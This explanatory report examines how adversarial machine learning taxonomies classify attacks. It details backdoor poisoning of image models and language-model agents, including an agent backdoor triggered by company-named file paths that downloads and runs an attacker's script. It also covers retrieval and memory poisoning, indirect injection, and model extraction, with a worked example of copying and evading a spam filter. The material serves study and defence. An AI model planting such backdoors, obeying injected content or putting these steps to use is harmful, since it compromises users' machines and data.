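# Attacks that straddle the categories of adversarial machine learning taxonomies

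## What are the categories, and how can an attack fall between them?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers classify the attacks with taxonomies, which ask when an attack happens, what it damages, and what the attacker controls. Each question is an axis, and each possible answer is a category on that axis. Shared categories let engineers and standards bodies use the same name for a threat and notice threats that nobody has built a test for. Most attacks fit clearly into one category on each axis, but a straddling attack fits more than one category on an axis, or none. Several of the best-known attacks straddle categories in this way.

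### Where an attacker can touch a model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters. During training, a procedure adjusts these parameters until the model does well on a collection of examples, the training data. Deployment is the period afterwards, when people use the finished model on new inputs.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as a case study, and the filter is simple enough to follow by hand. In training, it reads email already marked as spam or legitimate and gives each word a score based on how often the word occurs in each kind. These scores are the filter's parameters. In deployment, the filter combines the scores of the words in a new message and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

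An attacker can target this system at several points. Someone can shift the scores by sending mail that the filter will later train on, or reword a spam message to get around the scores without changing them. An insider might tamper with the code or overwrite the scores, and anyone with an account can send test messages and see which ones arrive.

Larger models go through the same two periods with more steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how developers train a large language model on text from the internet and then adjust it using example answers and people's comparisons of its outputs. One organisation may gather the data, another train the model and another build the application. Once in use, such a model often reads web pages or documents that outsiders wrote,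 so an attacker can reach it without interfering with its training or typing into it.

The line between training and deployment is also sometimes blurred. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that some systems train continuously. A spam filter that retrains every weekend may classify a message on Monday and train on it a few days later.

### The four axes

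Stage refers to whether the attacker acts during training or deployment. Poisoning, the standard attack during training, corrupts the training data or the model itself so that the resulting model misbehaves. Evasion, the standard attack during deployment, alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap" to try to get past a spam filter.

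*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of poisoning. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it may later let the pitch through.

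The axis of damage is the property an attack violates, and its categories come from ordinary computer security. Confidentiality means that information stays with those entitled to it, integrity means that the system behaves as intended, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. A stranger breaches confidentiality by reading a bank customer's statement, integrity by altering the balance, and availability by taking the bank's website offline.

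For the spam filter, evasion violates integrity because the filter keeps running but lets spam through. Huang and colleagues also built an attack on availability, called the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends messages containing a very large number of different words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it gives ordinary words higher spam scores and starts to block legitimate mail. The user may then switch the filter off, as the spammer intended.

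Vassilev and colleagues explain that adversarial machine learning tends to call the third property "privacy", using the word for everything that traditional security taxonomies would call confidentiality. The label therefore covers both extracting a company's model and exposing information about the people whose records trained it. When the two terms are distinguished, confidentiality concerns an owner's interest in keeping information secret, while privacy concerns a person's interest in what others can learn about them.

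Capability is what the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues name six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, which output a label or a number. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment, and the source code. The fifth, query access, is the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples. Two attackers who poison the training data at the same stage can therefore differ in capability. One might add emails already marked as legitimate, while the other must send emails that will fool whoever does the marking.

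Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the system. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) writes it as a list, θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model looks at, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four mounts a white-box attack. In a typical grey-box attack, the attacker knows X and f and collects substitute data from a similar source. The attacker then uses that data to train a surrogate model that imitates the target, and prepares the attack on the surrogate.

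A black-box attacker works only from the system's responses. Biggio and Roli doubt that such an attacker ever has zero knowledge, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that it takes pixels and roughly what it is for. A spammer who has the filter's table of word scores is at the white-box end, and one who can only see whether messages arrive is at the black-box end.

The categories of attacker capability and attacker knowledge partly overlap. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists feedback from the deployed classifier as knowledge an attacker may have, whereas Vassilev and colleagues classify query access, which is much the same thing, as a capability.

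### From Barreno to NIST

Barreno and colleagues had a network intrusion detector in mind in 2006, a system that labels traffic as normal or hostile, and they used three axes:

- Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the learner or analyse it offline.
- Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which hostile traffic passes as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.
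- Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted attacks on one or a few data points to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error of the right sort will do.

Barreno and colleagues set out the combinations of their axes in a table of eight cells and left one blank, the indiscriminate exploratory attack on availability. In their 2010 paper, they argued that the axes are independent and so give at least eight classes of attack.

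Neither version had a category for stolen information, although the 2006 paper mentions attacks that make a learner reveal information about its internal state. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third violation in 2011, noting that it differs in kind from the other two.

Barreno and colleagues introduced the influence axis in 2010 to describe the attacker's capability, but its two categories, "causative" and "exploratory", also indicate roughly when the attack happens. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) add in *Security Matters* that the axis partly captures the difference between white-box and black-box attacks. They also describe how the meaning of "targeted" changed. Barreno and colleagues used it to refer to the inputs an attacker cares about, while later work on image classifiers with thousands of classes used it to refer to the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. Biggio and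 Roli kept both senses and gave each its own axis.

NIST issued a draft taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in October 2019. Its current taxonomy, from March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive systems by the four axes described above, grouping learning method with stage. Specificity now appears only in the names of particular attacks, such as targeted poisoning.

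The main figure for predictive systems shows the attacker's objectives as three "disjointed circles", with availability, integrity and privacy at their centres. Capabilities are placed around the edge of each circle, with the names of attacks attached to them. The layout implies that an attack belongs to one circle, though some names appear at more than one. The older vocabulary is also still in use. *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment framework, divides attacks into causative and exploratory, and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) introduces the field through the three original axes.

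The names of the violations stayed the same while their meanings changed. In 2006 an integrity attack meant a false negative, in which a hostile item passes as harmless. That definition works for a detector with two possible answers, but it has no clear meaning for a vision system that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The NIST definition is therefore wider and covers any deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants.

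The definition of an availability attack changed more. It first meant an attack that causes a large number of classification errors. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, defines it as a denial of service to legitimate users, without mentioning errors, and Vassilev and colleagues define it as a loss of "timely and reliable access". Two taxonomies can therefore classify the same attack differently even if they agree on all the facts about it.

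### A grid with two empty cells

Biggio and Roli condensed their scheme into a small grid. The rows list the data the attacker can manipulate, and the columns list the attacker's possible goals. "Test data" here means the inputs a model receives in deployment.

| | Integrity: errors that leave normal operation intact | Availability: errors that disrupt normal operation | Privacy or confidentiality: queries that reveal secrets of the model or its users |
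|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | Empty | Model extraction; model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that lets later intrusions through, such as backdoors | Poisoning that maximises errors | Empty |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its parameters, architecture or behaviour. In model inversion, the attacker uses queries to recover sensitive information the system holds, such as the face template of someone enrolled in a face recognition system.

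Biggio and Roli label the rows as the attacker's capability, but most readers will interpret them as stages, which makes no difference in the simplest cases. The boundary between integrity and availability is less sharp than the grid suggests. Both columns consist of misclassifications, and they differ in whether the system continues to operate normally. The grid doesn't specify how many errors it takes to disrupt normal operation.

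Two cells hold only a dash: test data with availability, and training data with privacy. A dash could mean that the combination is impossible, that nobody has tried it, or that the definitions exclude it.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote that attacks using test data to harm the availability of a system's learning component "are not common". They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over training has easier routes. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues called such attacks possible in some applications but not currently of interest. Both remarks explain the gap by what attackers and researchers found worth doing at the time, which can change, and not by impossibility. The 2006 table could not have shown a gap for attacks on privacy through training data, because it had no privacy column.

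Newer grids still have empty cells. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (*Talk is (Not) Cheap*, 2026) sorted 507 kinds and methods of attack on deployed language models into a matrix of four targets and six techniques, and five of the 24 cells were empty. They attribute three of these to gaps in the literature and two to combinations that would require getting past two layers of defence at once.

An empty cell in the matrix is weak evidence that an attack does not exist. One of the five empty cells is for the theft of information through indirect injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. But when Iyer and colleagues mapped existing test suites onto the same matrix, they placed two of them, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, in that cell. The cell is probably empty because of how the attacks were classified. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction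 and emails out a private file has both come under the attacker's control and leaked information. The matrix allows only one cell per entry, and all but four of the 49 indirect injection entries were classified as hijacking.

### Four ways of straddling

Some attacks seem to straddle categories only because the label is applied to a technique rather than to a particular attack. Poisoning, for example, can target integrity or availability, but a given poisoner usually has only one of these aims. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists attacks separately from their impacts because one technique can serve several objectives. The harder cases are attacks that do not fit a single category even when fully described. This report's division of these cases into four groups is a working tool for comparison and does not come from any of the works above.

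An attack may take two values on one axis when the axis is defined for a single event but the attack requires two. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants the behaviour during training and triggers it once the model is in use.

An attack's category may depend on whose interests are considered, even when the facts of the attack are settled. For example, someone who works out that a particular patient's record helped to train a hospital's model has learned something about both the patient and the hospital's data, and the patient and the hospital may have different complaints.

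One attack may supply the means for another, which makes it hard to decide whether to classify the single step or the whole campaign. For example, a spammer can copy a filter by querying it, then practice evading the filter on the copy, where the owner cannot observe the attempts.

Finally, an attack may fit no category, because the list of categories is incomplete or the definitions are too narrow. For example, an input that a model answers correctly but very slowly causes neither a misclassification nor a leak, and the columns of Biggio and Roli's grid cover only those two outcomes.

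## Is a backdoor a training-time or a deployment-time attack?

A backdoor attack has two steps that can be months apart. During insertion, the attacker plants the hidden behaviour, and during activation, an input containing the trigger brings it out. Anyone who classifies the attack by stage must choose one step or record both.

### How BadNets works

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced what Vassilev and colleagues consider the first backdoor poisoning attack. In its scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a neural network sends the job to an outside company, which is the attacker. The user holds back some labelled examples, the validation set, to check the returned network.

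Their simplest target was a network that reads handwritten digits. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image.
2. The attacker copies some of the training images, lights the pixel in each copy and changes the label, so that a marked 7 might carry the label 8.
3. The attacker trains the network on the clean and altered images together.
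4. Once the network is in use, somebody shows it a 7 with the pixel lit, and it answers 8.

In the third step, ordinary training creates the backdoor, because a network can fit both the clean 7s and the marked ones only by letting the pixel determine the label.

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as conditions on the model. In simplified notation, let M be the network that honest training would have produced, M′ the attacker's network, and a* the lowest accuracy the user will accept. Then:

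- the accuracy of M′ on the validation set ≥ a*
- for every input x that contains the trigger, M′(x) = l(x), where l(x) is the attacker's chosen label and l(x) ≠ M(x)

Both conditions describe the network itself. It can meet them from the end of training onwards, even if nobody ever shows it the trigger.

The network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

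They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, depending on whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a detector without the backdoor. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each kind of sign separately might have noticed.

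The backdoor also survived some retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. An equivalent network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on triggered ones. In the US network, they had found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

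### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

In *BadNets* the attacker runs the training, but someone attacking a large language model can usually only publish text that a developer may later collect. Until recently, researchers assumed that the attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which for the largest models would be an impractical amount of text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a run of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text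 otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor in those tests made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well it worked.

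Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They poisoned only pretraining, the first and largest round of training, then trained the models in three clean rounds on example answers, human preferences and command-line tasks. Their backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine.

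When 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents, was poisoned, the attack worked well with one of two triggers. The agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of single attempts. Smaller agents issued it at least once on fewer prompts, 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

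Small numbers of documents did much less. Hu and colleagues never saw the command in five runs with 250 documents. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued it on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, middle and large agents. These are single runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute some of the irregularity to chance, but the results give little support to the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough for any backdoor. Running a command is harder to plant than gibberish, and these models also went through clean training afterwards. Either difference could explain the results, and the experiments do not separate them.

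The number of poisoned examples needed also varies in fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) used 10, tied to the instruction for a particular task. Averaged over 12 models, the attack succeeded 57.7% of the time when each example mentioned the attacker's chosen text five times, and 26.0% when each mentioned it once. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) needed more for a backdoor that makes a model answer Michael, but not control prompts, in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum appears to depend on how many examples the training procedure processes at once, which was 128 in this case.

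Getting documents into a training set is a separate obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. Placing 2,500 would take about 1.9 million pages.

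### Two ways to file the attack

A backdoor is arguably a training-time attack because the damage already exists when training ends. Gu and colleagues identified the neurons that carried it. A trigger also has little effect on a model without the backdoor. In one version of the traffic sign attack, the yellow square lowered the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, but the backdoored detector's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Hu and colleagues likewise never saw an unpoisoned agent issue the attacker's command, whatever the prompt.

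A backdoor can be called a deployment-time attack because it harms nobody until a triggering input arrives. After later training, the poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues never issued the command on a set of ordinary command-line requests. To a driver, the attack on the traffic sign detector would look like evasion. The attacker also chooses when and where to use the sticker that triggers it.

How a taxonomy classifies backdoors affects who pays attention to them. A company that buys finished models and trains nothing might skip a chapter on training-time attacks, even though it is the kind of user *BadNets* describes. A team that guards training data might overlook a threat listed only under deployment-time attacks.

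Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoors as poisoning, which places them at the training stage. But they also write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs at deployment. They qualify the training data requirement by adding that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, for example when the victim outsources training. Their statement concerns predictive systems and dates from March 2025, so it may not describe backdoors in general.

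### Testing the statement on variants

Targeted poisoning has no trigger. The attacker picks a particular input in advance, such as one photograph, and adds training examples that change the model's answer on it. In one method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the added examples are correctly labeled but resemble the chosen photograph in the model's internal representation. After training, the attacker only has to wait for the model to receive that photograph.

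Targeted poisoning therefore fits the statement, because the attacker needs to control only the training data. But it is also inserted at one time and activated later. This delay is not unique to backdoors, since all poisoning of training data takes effect after training.

The claim that no other attack needs both kinds of control is harder to assess. The spammer who sends a harmless message about watches to prepare a filter, then sends the sales pitch later, acts at both stages without planting a trigger. Whether this is a counterexample depends on what counts as controlling deployment inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe that capability as adding perturbations to inputs, and the spammer writes the pitch but does not perturb it.

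Triggers that occur naturally are a clearer problem for the statement. The more successful trigger in the experiments of Hu and colleagues was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths might well appear on that company's own machines. The attacker supplies only the poisoned documents, and an unsuspecting user types the trigger during ordinary work. The backdoor also generalised to paths that appeared in no poisoned document, with a success rate of 92.0%, compared with 92.2% on paths that did appear in one. Both rates were measured after the round of example answers.

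The alternative trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts at the largest size. The test prompts also differed, so this result does not show that natural triggers are inherently stronger. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where running a remote script is a plausible reply, while the punctuation appeared in unrelated tasks from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. They also reported no control in which a set-up request named a different path, so part of the 92.7% may reflect the type of request rather than the path. Either way, the attacker does nothing at deployment when the trigger is a file path.

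In earlier image attacks, people other than the attacker could also trigger a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition. An attacker can wear the sunglasses to trigger the backdoor, but someone who doesn't know about the attack can also trigger it by wearing them.

An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. In 2017, Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set the returned parameters by hand. Vassilev and colleagues describe several methods, which they call model poisoning. In one, the attacker works backwards from a trained network to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the network to respond to it. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, a dishonest participant can send an update containing a backdoor. Other attackers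 alter the network's structure instead of its weights.

None of these attackers needs to control the victim's training data. Someone who edits a model file in a public repository acts after training has ended and before deployment has begun. Vassilev and colleagues keep such attacks at the training stage by counting tampering by a supplier as poisoning. That convention is workable, but "training" then covers everything that happens before the model reaches its user.

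Compression complicates the timeline further. Users often shrink a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, which rounds its value. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose parameters that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded. As a toy example, 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same number, but one rounds to 0 and the other to 1. A user who tests the original model will find no backdoor, even with the right trigger, because the backdoor does not work until the model is compressed. The attack then has three steps: the attacker chooses the parameters, the user unknowingly activates the backdoor by compressing the model, and an input containing the trigger later sets it off.

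An attacker who poisons a training set and then sticks a note on a stop sign to trigger the backdoor controls both training data and deployment inputs. Backdoors with natural triggers don't require control of deployment inputs, and backdoors written into a model's weights don't require control of training data. In all three cases, someone inserts a backdoor and a later condition activates it.

### The same gap without any training

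Many AI agents keep notes between sessions or search a collection of documents before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step selects the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can add text to the notes or the collection can affect a later session without changing the model's parameters.

PoisonedRAG is an attack of this kind. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds documents written for that question to the collection. The search step must select these documents when somebody asks the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading them. Unrelated questions are unlikely to bring up the planted documents, which keeps the attack hidden. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of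 the time with five malicious documents for each target question.

Five documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, but they corrupt the answer to only one question, in one collection, and only while they remain there. A backdoor in the parameters is present wherever the model is used.

On the stage axis, a poisoned document store is purely a deployment-time attack, because the document is inserted and activated while the finished model is in use. This puts it in the same category as evasion, which takes effect at once. But a defender who finds a planted document has a problem much more like a backdoor, because the document may have been in the store for weeks and may have already affected many answers. The stage axis doesn't show this delay, though it does separate a backdoor's insertion during training from its activation during deployment.

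Counting any change to a system's stored information as training would avoid this problem, but it would also classify almost every message to an assistant with a memory as training data. The axis would then no longer separate attacks on how a model learns from attacks on what it reads.

### What "Agents of Chaos" recorded

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on AI agents and recorded insertion and activation in separate fields. They screened 186 papers, security advisories and incident reports published up to July 2026 and kept 98. Two coders coded these independently, and their disagreements were then adjudicated against the sources.

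The unit of analysis is the "atomic attack". Two descriptions count as different attacks if they differ in cause or in the part of the system attacked, or if differences in access, delivery, insertion, activation or an essential target make them different processes. Differences only in wording, the model attacked or the resulting harm are not enough. Counting this way gave 284 attacks. Each has one main class, chosen by its cause, and a separate record of its insertion point, its activation condition, and the attacker's access and objective.

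The most common combinations of insertion and activation included these:

| Where the attacker inserts content | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a tool | Choosing or using the tool | 33 |
| External content, such as a web page | Immediate processing | 28 |
| Skill package (reusable instructions and files for an agent) | Running or building code | 22 |
| Output of a tool | Immediate processing | 18 |
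| Message between agents | Spread from agent to agent | 16 |
| Prompt or other context | Immediate processing | 14 |
| Model weights, add-on parameters or templates | Match with a trigger | 13 |
| Skill package | Installation, loading or update | 11 |
| Route by which the agent writes to memory | Retrieval or recall | 10 |

Three of the nine combinations involve immediate processing, so insertion and activation nearly coincide. In the other six, the planted content activates only after some later event. Content inserted at the same point can also activate at different times. A malicious skill package may take effect when the user installs it or only when the agent runs its code, and a scan that covers one of those moments can miss the other.

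Truong-Le and colleagues classed 34 attacks as poisoning of memory or document stores, and 31 of these activate on retrieval or recall. All 19 backdoors activate on a match with a trigger, but the researchers acknowledge that this is close to true by definition, since they used the presence of a trigger to identify backdoors. Only 13 attacks in their table combine a trigger with insertion in weights, add-on parameters or templates, so at least six of the 19 backdoors must have entered by another route. Truong-Le and colleagues note that attackers can plant backdoors in an agent's skills, workflows, policies and tools, none of which requires training.

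The counts cover published research, so they don't measure how often attackers use each method. Truong-Le and colleagues also give no figure for how well their coders agreed on insertion or activation. Still, the review shows that both fields can be filled in for a large and varied set of attacks, including many that never change a model's parameters.

### Where defences act

The distinction has practical uses because a defence that works at one moment may be useless at another.

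At the insertion stage, developers can screen training data, prefer trusted sources and remove examples that look unusual. Vassilev and colleagues report that screening works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the data. It is difficult when an attack needs only a few documents. If 250 documents succeed and 100 fail, developers have to remove 150 of 250 planted documents to stop the attack. If the attacker plants 2,500, they have to remove 2,400, or 96%. The most effective documents in the experiments of Hu and colleagues were also hard to recognise, because they stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. At the largest size, this prose achieved 92.7% with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger.

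Some training methods limit the effect of poisoned examples that get past the filter. A developer can divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote, so that a few poisoned examples influence only a few votes.

Defenders can inspect the model between the backdoor's insertion and its activation. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker's first requirement is that the model pass them. At the largest model size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. More specialised methods search for a pattern that reliably changes the model's answers, or train a second model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first approach generally assumes a fixed trigger pattern, and the second can require training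 thousands of models for comparison.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German. It had almost no effect on the agents of Hu and colleagues, where the attack success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three clean rounds. A poisoned document store should be easier to repair, because a defender can read and delete a suspicious entry but cannot do the same with a single weight. But only 14 of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued repair a compromised state, and two more support recovery after an incident.

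When a backdoor activates, a defender can examine the input or the action that follows. Checking inputs might catch a string of ten rare punctuation marks, but removing every file path that contains a company's name would make the agent less useful. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking actions. Whatever the trigger, their agent must eventually run a command, and the operator can require human approval, restrict the agent to a list of permitted commands or run it in an isolated environment. Checking actions also works when nobody knows how the backdoor got in. It is less suited to a model that only classifies or answers questions, whose harmful output may look like any other answer.

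Evidence for most defences is thin at every point. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links in the literature between a specific safeguard and a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested 278 of these, and only 32 showed strong protection. AgentPoison is an attack that plants text in an agent's document store. The two defences tested against it, filtering out improbable text and rephrasing the user's query, gave limited protection.

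### Does splitting the stage axis settle the case?

If a taxonomy records insertion and activation separately, the attack in *BadNets* no longer straddles two categories, because the backdoor is inserted during training and activated during deployment. In an evasion attack, insertion and activation happen at the same time, which explains why a single stage was enough for the attacks that the early taxonomies were designed to cover.

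The split works only if the fields allow more values than "training" and "deployment". With only those two, a poisoned document store is labeled "deployment" in both fields, just like evasion, and an edited model file fits neither value well. Truong-Le and colleagues avoid this by recording where the content enters and what triggers it, instead of when each happens. A backdoor that stays dormant until the model is compressed needs another entry for the event that activates it.

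Two timing fields also don't record who activates the backdoor. A sticker on a stop sign and a file path typed by an employee both activate a backdoor in deployment, but only the sticker requires the attacker to be there. This difference belongs on the capability axis, which would have to record separately what the attacker controls at each of the two times. What the model does after the trigger appears, such as misreading a sign or leaking private data, belongs on the damage axis.

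When a taxonomy allows only one stage per attack, insertion is the better choice for a model backdoor, because the trigger does little or nothing without it and a planted backdoor may need no further help from the attacker. The label should cover everything up to the moment the user receives the model. If it covers only training, someone who downloads a tampered file will look for the attack in the wrong place.

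## Is model extraction theft or preparation for another attack?

Model extraction takes place entirely in deployment, so its timing is easier to classify than a backdoor's, but it is harder to settle whether the attacker has committed theft or prepared for another attack. Two attackers may send exactly the same queries, but a company that copies a rival's model to avoid paying for it has stolen something, while a spammer who copies a filter to practise on has only prepared for an attack.

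### Three queries to a spam filter

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that return a probability. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a spam filter has two features: x₁, the number of links per 100 words, and x₂, the number of exclamation marks per 100 words. Its probability that a message is spam is

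p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β))

and it blocks any message with p above 0.5. The attacker knows the formula and the features, but not the weights w₁ and w₂ or the bias β.

Taking the logarithm of the odds reverses the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β

The attacker can calculate the left side from the filter's output. The right side is linear in the three unknowns, so every query supplies one linear equation, and three test messages are enough:

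| Links, x₁ | Exclamation marks, x₂ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00669 | −5 | β = −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.11920 | −2 | w₁ + β = −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.26894 | −1 | w₂ + β = −1 |

The weights are therefore 3 and 4, and the bias is −5. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so extracting it takes d + 1 queries, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. This condition fails if none of the three messages contains an exclamation mark, and the attacker then can't determine w₂.

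The attacker now has a working copy of the filter and can use it for free. They can also use the same numbers to get spam past the original. A message with two links and one exclamation mark per 100 words has log-odds of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 5, so the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.993 and blocks it. The filter changes its answer on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The shortest route to that line is perpendicular to it, parallel to the weight vector (3, 4), and has length 5 / √(3² + 4²) = 1. Following it means removing 0.6 links and 0.8 exclamation marks per 100 words. At 1.4 links and 0.2 exclamation marks the log-odds are exactly 0, and any further cut in the same direction gets the message through.

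The owner's logs would show three short messages, whichever use the sender had in mind.

### Copying models from commercial services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this method to services that train a model on a customer's data and charge for each prediction. They trained the target models themselves, on public data. They recovered every two-class logistic regression they tried with d + 1 queries, which was 41 on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices, this would have cost less than 10 cents. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

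The equations do not work for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests. But the service BigML returned a confidence score with each answer, and the score usually identified the branch the input had reached. By changing one feature at a time and watching the score, Tramèr and colleagues mapped a whole tree with 1,150 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues list three motives for extraction: to avoid query charges, to learn about the training data, and to evade a detector. The copy itself is the goal only in the first. They also tested whether copying a face recognition model first reduces the number of queries needed for a later model inversion attack. The existing method needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct each face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Copying the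 model took about as many queries as reconstructing two faces directly, so it saves queries only for an attacker who wants more than two.

Sometimes extracting a model leaks its training data without any further attack. Kernel logistic regression, a less common type of model, includes some of its training examples in its formula. When Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters of one that stored 20 handwritten digits, they also recovered recognisable images of the digits.

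### A poor copy that worked

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had no use for a copy except to prepare evasion attacks. Their main target was a digit recogniser that the company MetaMind had trained for them automatically. It returned only a label for each image, with no probabilities, and they built a surrogate model in four steps:

1. They collected a few images, either 150 from a standard test set or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
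2. They asked the target to label the images and trained the surrogate on the answers.
3. They shifted each image slightly in a direction to which the surrogate's output was sensitive, added the shifted images to the set, and went back to the second step. The set doubled each time.
4. After six rounds, they calculated alterations that would fool the surrogate and sent the altered images to the target.

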